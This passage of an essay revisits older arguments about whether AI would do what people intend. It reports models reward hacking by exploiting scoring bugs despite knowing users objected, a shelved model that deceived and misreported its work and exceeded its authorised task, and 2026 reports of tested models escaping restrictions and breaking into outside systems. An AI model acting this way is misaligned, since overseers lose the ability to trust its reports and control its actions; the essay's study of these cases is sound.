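METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found cases like that of the open file. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers working on software development and AI research tasks. Some got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task's set-up. METR had tested the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make sure that the instructions were clear and that cheating was difficult, so confusing instructions are an unlikely explanation.

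When METR asked the models about their cheating, they disavowed such behavior and showed that they knew users didn't want it. METR concluded that the models understood people but seemed "misaligned with the user's goals".

This is the best evidence so far against premise 2 of the inference version, which said that if a machine knows what people mean, people can program it to do what they mean. The developers of these models had strong commercial reasons to want honest code, and their models could tell honest code from cheating when asked. But a model may not have considered the question while it was working, just as a driver who knows the speed limit may not be thinking about it on the motorway.

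*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* (2025), a smaller comparison from the same year, addressed part of that doubt. It tested five models in four situations, adapted from a chess experiment, one of METR's research tasks and two tests of whether a model would let someone shut it down. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most. It often cheated even when the instructions told it not to, so in those cases it didn't have to infer that cheating was forbidden.

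OpenAI's o1-preview came second. Of the three Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 cheated more than either the older Claude 3.5 or the newer Claude Opus 4. Claude 3.5 also judged which behaviour counted as cheating, so its own good result is somewhat suspect. The difference between o3 and the rest is harder to explain by bias in the judge.

These results also weaken Loosemore's version of the objection, which relied on the machine being incoherent. He expected a machine that plainly defeats the purpose of its task to blunder everywhere else. The models METR tested did defeat the purpose of their tasks, but they did it by finding and exploiting bugs, which takes skill. They weren't incoherent if their real goal was a high score, and even if they were, they were still competent programmers. Loosemore could reply that people caught them, and that fooling a scoring program is much easier than outwitting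 the human race. Both points are true, but he had claimed that such a machine would be too defective to get anywhere.

The evidence is mixed on the objection that an AI would know what we meant. Mitchell predicted that common sense and values would come with general intelligence, and language models did learn a great deal of both from human writing. But some models cheated even though they could say that cheating is wrong.

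Still, training often does what its developers intend. Barnett observed that GPT-4 generally followed people's intentions and kept within moral limits, as its developers had trained it to do. Anthropic has also used a method close to what Jiro wanted, called constitutional AI. Developers write principles in ordinary English, the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, and further training makes answers like the revised ones more likely. So telling a machine in English what you mean can be part of building it, which most people in the 2013 argument doubted.

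The comparison of the five models doesn't show how much such principles help. Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7, but both come from a company that has principles for its models, so something else must explain at least part of the difference. The amount of cheating did vary a good deal among the models, which would be odd if training inevitably produced a desire for high scores.

### "No one would ever", eight years on

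Torres had already corrected Pinker's 2018 remark that he knew of no projects to build a general AI. Companies now compete to sell models that write, program and carry out long tasks with little supervision, which also weakens Pinker's doubt that such a project would make commercial sense. He is still right that nobody has set out to build a paperclip maximizer, but the cheating models suggest that people trying to build a useful system can end up with one that has a goal they didn't want.

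His claim in Popular Science that AI, like other technology, is "tested before it is implemented" has held up better. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor when the company tested it, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" for anything regarding safety and alignment.

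OpenAI gave up something valuable by cancelling the release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the model had improved in other ways, including being less inclined to abandon hard tasks. OpenAI also announced the cancellation a day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome. The case is a very good example of the builders Pinker describes, who test a machine, dislike what they find and keep it from the public.

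It is less clear how far this case generalises. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, whereas Pinker's argument depends on such decisions being routine. The tests also worked because the model misbehaved in them, and the robot that does its chores until it is strong enough to threaten its owner would have passed.

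Pinker's answer to the fear of an all-powerful computer that nobody could switch off was "Don't build one." OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra and only afterwards decided not to release it. Withholding a food processor from sale is about as safe as not building it, but an AI model can act while its developer is still testing it. In 2018 Pinker could write that no program had made a move towards taking over its lab. But during 2026, as The Free Press Journal and others reported, AI models that companies were still testing escaped their restrictions and broke into outside computer systems.

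Those incidents count against the assumption that a machine can be tested safely before it is given any power. Pinker asked who would give a machine control of anything before testing it, but testers have to give a model some control to find out whether it will stay within its authority on a long task. They have to let it use tools, write programs and sometimes reach a network. They can limit that access, but if they limit it too much, they will learn little about what the model would do without the limits.
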